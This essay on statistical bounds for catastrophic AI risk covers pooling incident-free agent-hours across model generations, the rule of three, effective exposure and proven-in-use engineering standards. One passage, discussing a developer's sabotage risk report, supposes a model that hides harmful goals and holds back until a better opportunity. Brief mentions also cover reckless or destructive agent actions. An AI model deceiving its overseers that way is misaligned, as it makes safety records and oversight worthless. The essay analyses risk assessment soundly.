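# Pooling incident-free exposure across successive AI models

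## What an incident-free record measures

AI developers replace their models every few months. A developer arguing that its newest model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can point to a long period of use in which its models caused none, but most of that use involved older and usually weaker models. Pooling means combining the records of several models and treating them as one. How much pooling is justified depends on how similar the models are.

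Suppose a developer has run three AI models over several years without a catastrophe, and has now run a fourth, more capable model for a few months, also without one. The developer wants to state an upper limit on how often the fourth model will cause a catastrophe. It could count the whole period, only the fourth model's months, or those months plus some fraction of the earlier years.

"Without a catastrophe" is a much weaker condition than "without an incident". *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, gives 149 documented AI harm incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, so the record is clean only if it counts a far more serious kind of event. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A developer might instead count mass-casualty attacks carried out with a model's help. The same statistics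 apply to either event, provided that the developer fixes the definition in advance and would notice the event if it happened.

### Hazard

A model's hazard is the expected number of catastrophic incidents per unit of exposure, given its safeguards and actual use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures hazard in calendar time, as the monthly chance of catastrophe among worlds that have so far escaped it. If hazards over some period sum to H, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.386 means a probability of 75 percent. When H is small, the probability is almost equal to H.

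The same paper distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A record in hours of use is evidence about the first danger but provides little evidence about the second, because a developer with four models has taken the training step only four times, however many hours the models ran afterwards.

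Hazard depends on both the model and the environment it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes the chance that an agent oversteps its permitted scope as the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. The same model therefore has a different hazard behind a strict permission system than it does when a customer gives it a company's passwords.

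The usual statistical methods require the failure probability to stay the same between the past record and the future use. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that these methods therefore assume any change to a system or its use invalidates the earlier evidence. Applied strictly, this assumption would prevent a developer that adjusts its filters every week from ever building up a record. The working compromise is to divide the history into generations. A generation is a model release that the analyst treats as having its own hazard, and it includes minor updates to the same model, although developers differ on which updates count as minor.

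### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as the opportunity for harm to occur, and borrow from epidemiology the rule that an analyst must estimate it separately from harm. Otherwise a more dangerous system looks the same as a more widely used one. A dangerous model can also have no recorded incidents because hardly anyone has used it. This is why Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, insist that exposure is part of the claim, not a correction to add afterwards.

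Exposure should be measured in a unit that tracks the risk. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven autonomously. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that for flight-control software a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because the risk peaks at take-off and landing.

An hour of autonomous work by an AI model should not count the same as an hour of chat. In chat, a person usually reads each answer before anything happens in the world, but a model working autonomously may run hundreds of commands in an hour that nobody reads. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work to agents. In one week of June 2026, 60.3 percent of Codex turns used an external tool, against 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns. Calendar time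 is also a poor unit, because one person can run many agents at once. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest one percent of Codex users inside the company regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. Counting agent-hours, meaning one agent working for one hour, at least accounts for agents running in parallel.

Agent-hours are still a rough measure of exposure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, which are actions agents take through software. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If a catastrophe requires an irreversible action, less than one action in a hundred counts as exposure to it. Kharazian's *No sign of autonomous AI in spending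 data* (2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use. A record made up mostly of supervised weekday work is weak evidence about agents that run alone.

How much an incident-free record shows also depends on whether the agent can build on its earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails all forty times. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures support a claim, at 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at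 single steps. If the agent instead keeps every step it has passed, the same failures support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, an assumption the test does not check. By the same logic, an hour of work by an agent with a lasting memory may well be more exposure than an hour by one that starts afresh each time.

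### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model has gone through an exposure T, measured in the developer's chosen unit, without a catastrophe, and that its hazard h was constant throughout. If T is divided into n short slices, each has a chance hT/n of a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−hT) as the slices get shorter. Littlewood and Strigini use the same constant-rate model for software that has never failed. They defend it by arguing that only the first failure matters, so complications such as one fault hiding another do not arise.

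A high hazard makes a clean record unlikely. The bound is the hazard at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−hT) = 0.05, so hT = ln 20 = 2.996, and h = 2.996/T.

This bound, rounded to 3/T, is the "rule of three", which has long been used in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without the complication, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. This version counts separate occasions instead of continuous time. Engineers who count this way call the quantity the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen request. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent changes the 2.996 to 4.605, which raises the bound by only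 about half.

The 95 percent describes the method and is not the probability that the hazard lies below the bound. If many developers computed bounds in this way, at least 95 percent of the bounds would lie above the true hazard. The blog Decision Science News shows similar behaviour in simulated data. Littlewood and Strigini find this reading of the 95 percent rather contrived because it relies on experiments that nobody performed. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the hazard and updates it on the record. They calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, the chance of surviving a further exposure t after T without failure is T/(T + t). After 100 million clean hours, such an observer should give even odds to another 100 million without failure.

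The formula 2.996/T corresponds to a prior that spreads belief evenly over all possible hazards. With that prior, there is a 95 percent probability that the hazard is below 2.996/T, so the two readings happen to give the same number. A different prior would give a different bound.

The true hazard may be a thousandth of the bound, or zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it either. A pocket calculator with 100 million incident-free hours has the same bound as a frontier model with the same record, because the formula depends only on exposure. Even for an observer with no prior opinion, the expected hazard is only 1/T, a third of the bound. If the hazard equalled the bound, we would expect three catastrophes in the record, which contains none.

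Taking an upper bound as an estimate is a bigger mistake when several bounds go into one calculation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later predictions and decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines such bounds. If an analyst bounded four generations separately and took each bound as an estimate, the total would be twelve expected catastrophes over a history with none. If that total were right, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be about six in a million.

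### Four generations and two bounds

Real figures for a developer's exposure are hard to find. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public. California's reporting law covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events at a handful of frontier developers. New York's will do the same from 2027, and neither law requires public disclosure. An invented record is therefore more useful for showing the arithmetic.

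Suppose four successive generations of models have 400 million, 300 million, 200 million and 100 million agent-hours of exposure, with no catastrophic incident in any of them. The fourth has the least exposure because it has just been released. Use is growing quickly (Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026), so a real fourth generation could soon overtake its predecessors, but it would still have no exposure on the day of its release.

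If all 1,000 million hours count, the bound on the newest model's hazard is 2.996/1,000, or 0.003 catastrophic incidents per million agent-hours. If only its own 100 million count, the bound is 0.03.

The difference is large in practice. If the fourth model runs for another 100 million hours, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 26 percent at a hazard of 0.003 per million hours, and 95 percent at 0.03. Even 26 percent is far too high to accept, so a billion clean hours is not much evidence when the event is this bad. The bound from all four generations is three in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, where the catastrophe is the loss of one aircraft.

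So the same incident-free record supports two limits that differ by a factor of ten, and the dispute over pooling is about where between them the newest model's limit should fall. Counting half of the earlier hours, for example, would put the limit at about 0.0054.

### Exchangeability

Using the hours from earlier models requires a judgment that the models are similar. Statisticians call a set of models exchangeable with respect to hazard when an assessor has no reason to expect one model's hazard to be higher than another's. Shuffling the names of the four models would not change the assessor's expectations. The hazards may still differ, as long as nobody can say in advance which models have the higher ones. Adding all the hours together requires the stronger assumption that the hazards are equal.

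Littlewood and Strigini say that experience with past products supports a forecast for a new one only if the new one belongs to the same population, and it may have some important feature that none of the old ones had. They add that there is no convincing measure of similarity for software that could settle whether it belongs. In the example, the assessor already knows that the fourth model differs from the other three in being more capable. Greater capability is a reason to expect a higher hazard unless the safeguards have improved to match. If the hazard has risen, 0.003 is too low a limit for the newest model.

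## Complete pooling, and what rising hazard does to it

Complete pooling adds up the exposure of all four generations, which gave the bound of 0.003 catastrophic incidents per million agent-hours. To see what this bound means if the four hazards differ, we can write the probability of no catastrophic incidents in any generation, with a separate hazard for each.

### The pooled likelihood

Call the hazards h₁ to h₄ and the exposures T₁ to T₄, with the fourth generation the newest. Generation i gets through its exposure without a catastrophe with probability e^(−hᵢTᵢ). Once the hazards are fixed, one model's luck has no bearing on the next model's, so the four probabilities multiply and the exponents add:

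P(no incident) = e^(−(h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + h₃T₃ + h₄T₄)).

The sum in the exponent is the number of catastrophes we should have expected over the whole history. Setting the probability to 5 percent, as for a single model's zero-failure bound, gives

h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + h₃T₃ + h₄T₄ ≤ 2.996.

Dividing both sides by the total exposure turns the left side into an average of the four hazards, weighted by each generation's exposure. The pooled record therefore puts an upper limit of 0.003 on this average, whether or not the hazards are equal. This limit applies to how dangerous the developer's models have been on average so far and requires no further assumptions, but the newest model's hazard is a different quantity.

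The clean record limits the total number of expected catastrophes across the four generations to 2.996, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among them. If the first three models had no hazard, the fourth could account for the whole total in its 100 million hours. Its hazard could then be as high as 0.03, the same limit that its own record gives.

Engineers meet the same problem in fleets of machines. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) models a fleet's failure rate as the sum of the hazards at each age, weighted by the number of parts of that age. Treating that hazard as constant hides both the early failures of new parts and the later period when a whole batch wears out together. Engineers can find this pattern by sorting observed failures by age, but a developer that has had no catastrophes has no such data. Whatever trend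 we assume, a clean record is almost certain if the hazards are low enough, so the record can't show whether hazard has been rising, and evidence about that has to come from other sources.

### Constant, falling and rising hazard

The pooled bound also holds for the newest model if that model's hazard is no higher than the exposure-weighted average. If the hazard is constant, the two are equal and 0.003 is correct.

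If hazard has been falling, the newest model is safer than the average and 0.003 is a cautious limit. Engineers usually hope for this when they test a product, analyse each failure and fix the cause. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence systems, describes a common pattern called Duane's postulate: the number of failures so far, N(T), divided by the test time so far, T, falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so N(T)/T = aT^(−b). Multiplying by T and differentiating gives the current failure rate, which is (1 − b) times the average to date. With b = 0.4, the product now fails at 60 percent of its average rate.

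If hazard has been rising, the newest model is more dangerous than the average, and 0.003 is too low for it. The formula for reliability growth still applies, but b is negative. With b = −0.5, the current rate is one and a half times the average.

None of this requires hazard to rise or fall steadily from one model to the next. If a developer's second model was unusually dangerous, the fourth could be more dangerous than the third but still safer than the exposure-weighted average, and the pooled bound would then hold. But that average gives the most weight to the models people used most, which in the example are the oldest ones.

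### Effective exposure

How far off the pooled bound is depends on the ratio of each old hazard to the new one. Write h_new for the newest model's hazard. Each term hᵢTᵢ equals h_new × Tᵢ(hᵢ/h_new), so the whole sum is h_new multiplied by

T_eff = the sum of Tᵢhᵢ/h_new over all generations.

T_eff is the effective exposure, and the bound on the newest model's hazard becomes 2.996/T_eff. An incident-free hour with a model that has half the newest model's hazard counts as half an hour, because it provides half as much evidence that the hazard is low.

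Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that after a small change to a system, the old record is still evidence, though slightly less relevant, and that the hard part is quantifying the loss. Effective exposure is one way to quantify it if the assessor is willing to specify the ratios.

Suppose that hazard doubles with each generation. The first model then has an eighth of the newest model's hazard, the second a quarter and the third a half:

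T_eff = 400/8 + 300/4 + 200/2 + 100 = 50 + 75 + 100 + 100 = 325.

The 1,000 million hours shrink to 325 million, and the bound rises from 0.003 to 0.0092. The first model now contributes the least, although it has the longest record of the four. If hazard grows tenfold each generation, the earlier models contribute 0.4, 3 and 20 million hours. Adding the newest model's 100 million gives about 123 million hours and a bound of 0.024, so the developer gains very little by keeping the old records.

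| Hazard with each new generation | Effective exposure (million agent-hours) | Bound on the newest model (per million) | Confidence that its hazard is below 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 4,900 | 0.0006 | over 99.9% |
| Stays the same | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 95% |
| Rises by 20 percent | 706 | 0.0042 | 88% |
| Doubles | 325 | 0.0092 | 62% |
| Grows tenfold | 123 | 0.024 | 31% |

The last column shows the same error in another way. If hazard doubles each generation and the newest model's hazard is exactly 0.003, the expected number of catastrophes over the whole history is only 0.97. The probability of a clean record is then 38 percent, rather than the 5 percent given by the pooled calculation. A developer that claims 95 percent confidence in the 0.003 figure is therefore justified in claiming only 62 percent.

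The change also matters for decisions. At a hazard of 0.0092 per million hours, another 100 million hours of the newest model would carry a 60 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 26 percent at the pooled bound.

The hazard could also jump sharply at the latest release instead of rising steadily, which would discount all the earlier exposure. If the first three models were equally dangerous and the fourth is five times as dangerous, the 900 million older hours count as 180 million. The effective exposure is then 280 million hours and the bound is 0.011, slightly worse than with three successive doublings.

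The familiar example of the turkey that is fed every day until it is killed shows that a run of good days can mislead. The calculation also estimates how large the error is. That estimate depends on an assumed rate at which the hazard rises, and a later section accounts for uncertainty in this rate by giving it a probability distribution.

### Release day

On the day the fourth model is released, it has no hours of its own. The pooled record contains 900 million hours, all from the older models, and the pooled bound is 0.0033.

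If hazard doubles each generation, those hours are equivalent to 50 + 75 + 100 = 225 million hours of the new model, and the bound should be 0.013, four times the pooled one. If hazard grows tenfold each generation, they are equivalent to 23.4 million hours, and the bound should be 0.128, or 38 times the pooled one. The developer's stated 95 percent confidence in the pooled bound would actually be 53 percent with doubling and about 8 percent with tenfold growth.

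If each generation is at least r times as dangerous as the one before, then on release day every hour in the record comes from a model with at most 1/r of the new model's hazard. The pooled bound is therefore too low by a factor of at least r, and by more if much of the record comes from models older than its immediate predecessor.

This is a problem because developers most want to use the old record on release day. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues study how experience with one version of a self-driving car can support claims about the next. They find that a large failure-free record for the old version helps a lot while the new one has little experience, and that the advantage shrinks as the new version builds up its own record. Their result depends on a strong belief that the change was an improvement. Without some such belief, adding the old exposure to the new is most likely to mislead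 at release.

### How growing use limits the error

However steep the rise, the newest model's own hours always count in full. The effective exposure can't fall below them, so the correct bound can't exceed the pooled bound by more than

total exposure / the newest model's own exposure.

In the example this limit is 1,000/100 = 10. On release day there is no limit, since the denominator is zero. But the limit tightens as people move to the new model, and it tightens quickly if use is growing.

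Suppose that over a long history each generation gets g times the exposure of the one before and has r times its hazard. A model k generations back has 1/g^k of the newest model's exposure, and its contribution to effective exposure is smaller still, at 1/(rg)^k. Summing both series gives the share of the pooled exposure that is effective:

T_eff/T = (1 − 1/g)/(1 − 1/(rg)).

With use tripling (g = 3) and hazard doubling (r = 2), the share is 0.667/0.833 = 0.8. The pooled bound is too low by a factor of only 1.25, even though hazard has doubled repeatedly throughout the developer's history. When use triples, two thirds of all exposure belongs to the newest model, so no rate of rise in hazard could push the factor above 1.5.

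These figures describe a generation at the end of its time as the newest model. For the same developer on release day, the share is (g − 1)/(rg − 1), or 0.4, and the pooled bound is too low by a factor of 2.5. The factor falls to 2.0 once the new model has logged a tenth of its eventual hours, and to about 1.4 once it has logged half. The error is largest just after a release and shrinks as the newest model comes to dominate use. A developer that replaces its models every few months therefore spends a fair amount of its time in the period when the error is large.

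If use stays flat, however, a longer history makes the pooled bound less accurate. If every generation has equal exposure and the hazard doubles each time, all the earlier models together add no more than one generation's worth of effective exposure, while the pooled total keeps growing. After ten generations, the pooled bound would be too low by a factor of about five.

When use grows fast, the developer learns about the newest model's hazard sooner because the world is exposed to more of it, but the model is no safer. If hazard doubles and exposure triples, the expected number of catastrophes per generation rises sixfold.

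### The best case for complete pooling

A defender of pooling all 1,000 million hours would probably say that successive models come from much the same training process, that safeguards improve with each release, and that the sample is enormous.

The argument for assuming constant hazard across successive models is that they are trained similarly. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes a version of this argument. Anthropic's earlier models had been widely used, including for fairly high-stakes work, so if any of them had been consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, signs of this would likely have surfaced. Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, so Anthropic expects it to lack such goals as well. The report does not add up hours of use or compute a rate.

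The company adds that this is "not a fully general form of argument". It depends on experience with a model that was similarly trained and not dramatically less capable, and that gave no serious warning signs although many people were looking for them. These conditions suggest that hazard changed little at the latest step. If hazard rose by only 20 percent per generation, the bound in the table is 0.0042, and few decisions would change if it were 0.003 instead.

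The argument has a gap even when the models are similar. Anthropic concedes that a model could have harmful goals and hold back to avoid being caught. It thinks this is very unlikely for models at or below the frontier of the time, because it would expect intermediate failures to reveal the problem. But if a model were waiting for a better opportunity, its incident-free hours would be weak evidence of how it would act when that opportunity came, and no conversion factor between generations would correct for that.

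Hazard might fall across successive models because safeguards improve, and evidence from lesser failures gives this some support. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and does better on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. These failures happen often enough for a developer to find them and train them away, much as in reliability growth. Nobody has had a catastrophe to analyse and fix, so any reduction in the risk of one has to come indirectly, through work on lesser failures.

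Hazard also depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it can rise even when a model attempts fewer bad actions. If a new model makes half as many attempts per hour and is four times as likely to succeed, its hazard has doubled. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a similar case in Claude Mythos Preview, the more powerful model that followed Opus 4.6. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released and said that its monitoring had improved, yet it judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was much more capable and people gave it more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with mountain guides, which is that a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, presumably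 because the seasoned guide takes them up harder mountains.

So the developer itself thought the hazard was rising in this case, despite similar methods and better safeguards. Anthropic also said the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its experience with previous models. It still gave that experience some weight, which fits a partial discount better than either extreme. These are judgments, not measured catastrophe rates, but a company has little to gain from overstating the danger of its own product. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate again that August, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

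A larger sample does not show which case applies. If every generation in the example had ten times the exposure, the pooled bound would fall to 0.0003 and the correct bound with doubling would fall to 0.00092, so the ratio between them would still be about three. The larger sample does leave more room for error, because a developer that only needs to show a hazard below 0.003 could then do so even if hazard had been doubling, which it could not do with the original 1,000 million hours.

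Exposure of the newest model itself does reduce the ratio. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. There was less of this evidence for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic released it only to a limited set of customers. The restriction removed some routes to catastrophe, but it also slowed the accumulation of exposure for the newest model, which is the only part of the record that needs no discount for a change of model.

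## No pooling: starting the count again at each release

Without pooling, a developer bounds each model's hazard using only that model's own exposure. In the example, this gives the limit of 0.03 catastrophic incidents per million agent-hours, but on release day it gives no limit.

### Why old hours can be worth nothing

Suppose an assessor will assume only that hazard has not fallen from one generation to the next, so h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ h₃ ≤ h₄. The probability of the clean record splits into two factors:

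P(no incident) = e^(−h₄T₄) × e^(−(h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + h₃T₃)).

The 95 percent bound is the highest h₄ at which the clean record could still have had a 5 percent chance, under some set of earlier hazards that the assumption allows. The assumption always allows the earlier hazards to be zero, whatever h₄ is. The second factor is then 1, which is as large as it can get, and the bound comes from the first factor alone:

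e^(−h₄T₄) = 0.05, so h₄ = 2.996/T₄ = 0.03.

The earlier exposures have dropped out. The first three models could have run for a trillion hours without changing the result.

Setting the old hazards to zero can be realistic, because a model too weak to carry out any part of a catastrophe has a hazard of about zero. Its record would be clean whether or not its successors were safe.

If the assessor assumes instead that hazard has not risen, the pooled bound of 0.003 holds.

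Between these two cases, the assessor might accept that hazard has risen but put a limit on how much. If each generation has at most r times the hazard of the one before, the earlier hazards are at least h₄/r, h₄/r² and h₄/r³, going backwards. The bound becomes

2.996 / (T₄ + T₃/r + T₂/r² + T₁/r³).

The denominator is the effective exposure for a hazard that grows by a factor of r at each release. Here r is only an upper bound on the growth factor, and the assessor doesn't need to know the actual trend.

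| Most that hazard can rise per generation | Bound now (per million agent-hours) | Bound on release day |
|---|---|---|
| No rise | 0.003 | 0.0033 |
| 2 times | 0.0092 | 0.013 |
| 5 times | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| 10 times | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| 100 times | 0.029 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 0.030 | None |

On release day, even a loose ceiling on how much hazard rose at each release gives the developer some bound, which it would otherwise lack. Once the newest model has 100 million hours of its own, a loose ceiling barely helps. To halve the 0.03 bound, the assessor has to be confident that hazard rose by a factor of no more than about 3.3 at each release.

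### The engineering rule

Engineers who certify safety equipment have a version of this rule. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant when it overheats. It grades these functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For equipment that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. A company can sometimes justify a component by its history of use, and the component is then called "proven in use".

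According to Salako and colleagues, the standard accepts such experience only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, but its wording is looser than that. Ladkin (2013) points out in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* that the software part of the 2010 edition asks only for "sufficiently similar" use, and he thinks this requirement should be tightened. Omron, which makes industrial components, describes a similar rule in the part on hardware and whole systems. Under this rule, earlier conditions must be the same or sufficiently close, and if they differ in any way, the claim also needs analysis and testing. The 2010 edition is still in force, but on 13 November 2026 IEC, which publishes the standard, closed voting on a new edition of Part 7 that rewrites the annex on proven in use.

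The demand for identity comes mainly from the statistics. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, say that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never occurs in the operating history. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

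A company that wants to use an operating record has to know which version produced each hour of it. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding" and lists firmware revision records, hours in use and a clearly comparable application among the minimum evidence.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* reports that nearly 500,000 failure-free hours, with no updated versions, give 99 percent confidence in what the chapter describes as 100,000 hours without failure. More precisely, in Ladkin and Littlewood's tables, 460,000 failure-free hours give 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, which is the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level. This is the zero-failure bound with 4.605 in place of 2.996. Software that failed at a rate of exactly one per 100,000 hours would still have a 63 percent chance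 of failing at some point in the next 100,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to changes in the software itself. An attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, and there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to become confident that the program is at least as reliable as before except to run the new version for a long time and see no failure from the fix. This is the practical counterpart of the proof above, since the old version's record puts no limit on how much worse the new version could be.

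### What starting again costs

Very low failure rates take a very long time to demonstrate, even for software that never changes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor with no prior opinion needs a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years for a single copy, before giving even odds to a billion more. Prior belief can replace some of the testing, but in their example of a program that needs a median time to failure of a million hours and is tested for only a thousand, the assessor must practically believe in the million from the start. One way around this, they say, is to avoid needing such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

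Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. In a widely cited study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles cars would have to drive to demonstrate a given level of safety. It used the zero-failure method and that method's extension to records with some failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reexamine that study and suggest one death per 10 billion miles as the kind of rate manufacturers might eventually achieve. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 30 billion miles without a death. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads at the time. They add that RAND's constant-rate model suits an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions, whereas manufacturers update their cars during testing. If each significant update restarted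 the count, the 30 billion miles would have to come from a single version.

AI developers can gather hours much faster than carmakers, because they can run many copies of a model at once. One agent working without a break provides about 730 hours a month. The table shows how many such agents are needed to reach various bounds from a new model's own record, assuming no catastrophe occurs.

| Bound (per million agent-hours) | Clean hours needed | Copies for 3 months | Copies for 6 months |
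|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, the fourth model's present bound | 100 million | 46,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.003, the pooled bound | 1 billion | 456,000 | 228,000 |
| 0.001, the airliner requirement | 3 billion | 1.4 million | 680,000 |
| 0.0001, a 1 percent risk per 100 million hours | 30 billion | 14 million | 6.8 million |

Each copy is an agent that never stops, so the number of users can be smaller or larger than the number of copies. OpenAI's heaviest internal Codex users run 60 agent-hours a day, so each counts as two and a half copies, and about 180,000 such users would supply a billion hours in three months. Someone who runs an agent for an hour a day counts as a twenty-fourth of a copy.

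Suppose the fourth model took two months to gather its 100 million hours. At that pace, it needs another 18 months to match the pooled bound. If the developer replaces it after six months in total, it will have reached 300 million hours and a bound of 0.01, and its successor will start from zero. If use never grew and every model lasted six months, each one would end with that same bound. After ten years without an incident, the developer could then make no stronger claim about the newest model than it could make about the first model after six months.

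Growing use would improve the bound with each generation, and a developer could speed this up by running more copies. But gathering a given number of hours is equally dangerous whether a few copies run for a long time or many run for a short time. If the true hazard is 0.003 per million hours, gathering a billion hours has a 95 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. If the hazard is a tenth of that, the chance is 26 percent, and at a hundredth it is 3 percent. So collecting the evidence is reasonably safe only if the model is already far safer than the bound the evidence is meant to establish.

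Running many copies at once has other drawbacks. It leaves the developer less time to notice smaller failures and stop. All the copies also see the same three months of news, software and attackers, so a billion hours gathered in that time provide no evidence about conditions that arise only later. Testing in a sealed environment avoids the danger, but the developer has to argue that the model would behave the same way outside it.

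### Whether discarding the old record is a mistake

Salako and colleagues think one might reasonably call the strict rule "too Draconian". They accept that even a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but say this is rare, so discarding the whole record after every change wastes useful evidence. This waste concerns them most when the required reliability is very high, because operation routinely provides too little evidence in those cases even without discarding any. Catastrophic risk from AI is clearly such a case.

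I think they are right about small changes.

A developer that corrects one line in a filter still knows a great deal about its model. A rule that leaves the developer with no bound immediately after that change is therefore hard to defend.

Opponents of pooling reply that the developer has to argue that the old record is relevant and can't presume it. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* firmly rejects the idea that an assessor could relax the conditions a little and accept a little less confidence in return. Software contains many points where a tiny difference in input sends it down a different path, so a slight change in use can produce a large change in behaviour.

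Ladkin illustrates this with an invented temperature sensor. Its software has run for half a million hours without failing, and the supplier installs the sensor, with slightly different supporting chips, in a new plant. An assessor judges the old and new uses sufficiently similar. But the new chips report errors more often, and the plant regularly runs in conditions that the old plants reached only just before shutting down. A memory area fills up, and the sensor starts to fail about once every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 allows one failure in roughly eleven years.

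A developer's sincere assurances don't settle relevance either. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who told assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals and that they had tried to make sure it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Much of this disagreement is about how often a change makes things much worse, and a company with a long history of similar changes can check its records. But a new generation of AI model changes far more than a bug fix does, so the rarity of disastrous bug fixes is weak evidence about how likely a new generation is to make things much worse.

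A developer might appeal to its methods instead, since they produced three acceptable models in a row. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an assessor with no prior opinion, the chance of success on the next attempt after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes give the fourth model an 80 percent chance of being acceptable, however many hours the first three ran. They consider even this probably optimistic, because the products may not be similar enough. The record is some evidence, which starting the count again would discard, but it falls well short of 95 percent confidence.

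The strict rule would also exclude much of the newest model's own record. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. They can't see how the client could show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, given how many combinations are possible. People's requests to an AI model vary at least as much, and they change from month to month. An assessor who counts last month's hours for the current model has already accepted similar rather than identical conditions.

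### Which changes restart the count

No pooling also requires deciding what counts as a new model. Suppose the fourth model gathered 100 million hours over eight weeks, and the developer adjusted its safeguards every week. If every adjustment restarts the count, each version has about 12.5 million hours and a bound of 0.24. If only a new generation restarts it, the bound is 0.03. If nothing restarts it, the result is complete pooling, with a bound of 0.003. The same record can therefore give bounds that differ by a factor of 80, and a developer that chooses the definition afterwards can choose among them.

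Restarting the count at every patch also discourages patching. In Ladkin's story, the supplier repairs the sensor's software and must build a new record for the repaired version. It gathers half a million incident-free hours, but a customer with a SIL 2 application needs millions. The customer goes to a competitor that keeps poorer logs and never changes its software. An AI developer under the same rule would lose its bound each time it fixed a security flaw.

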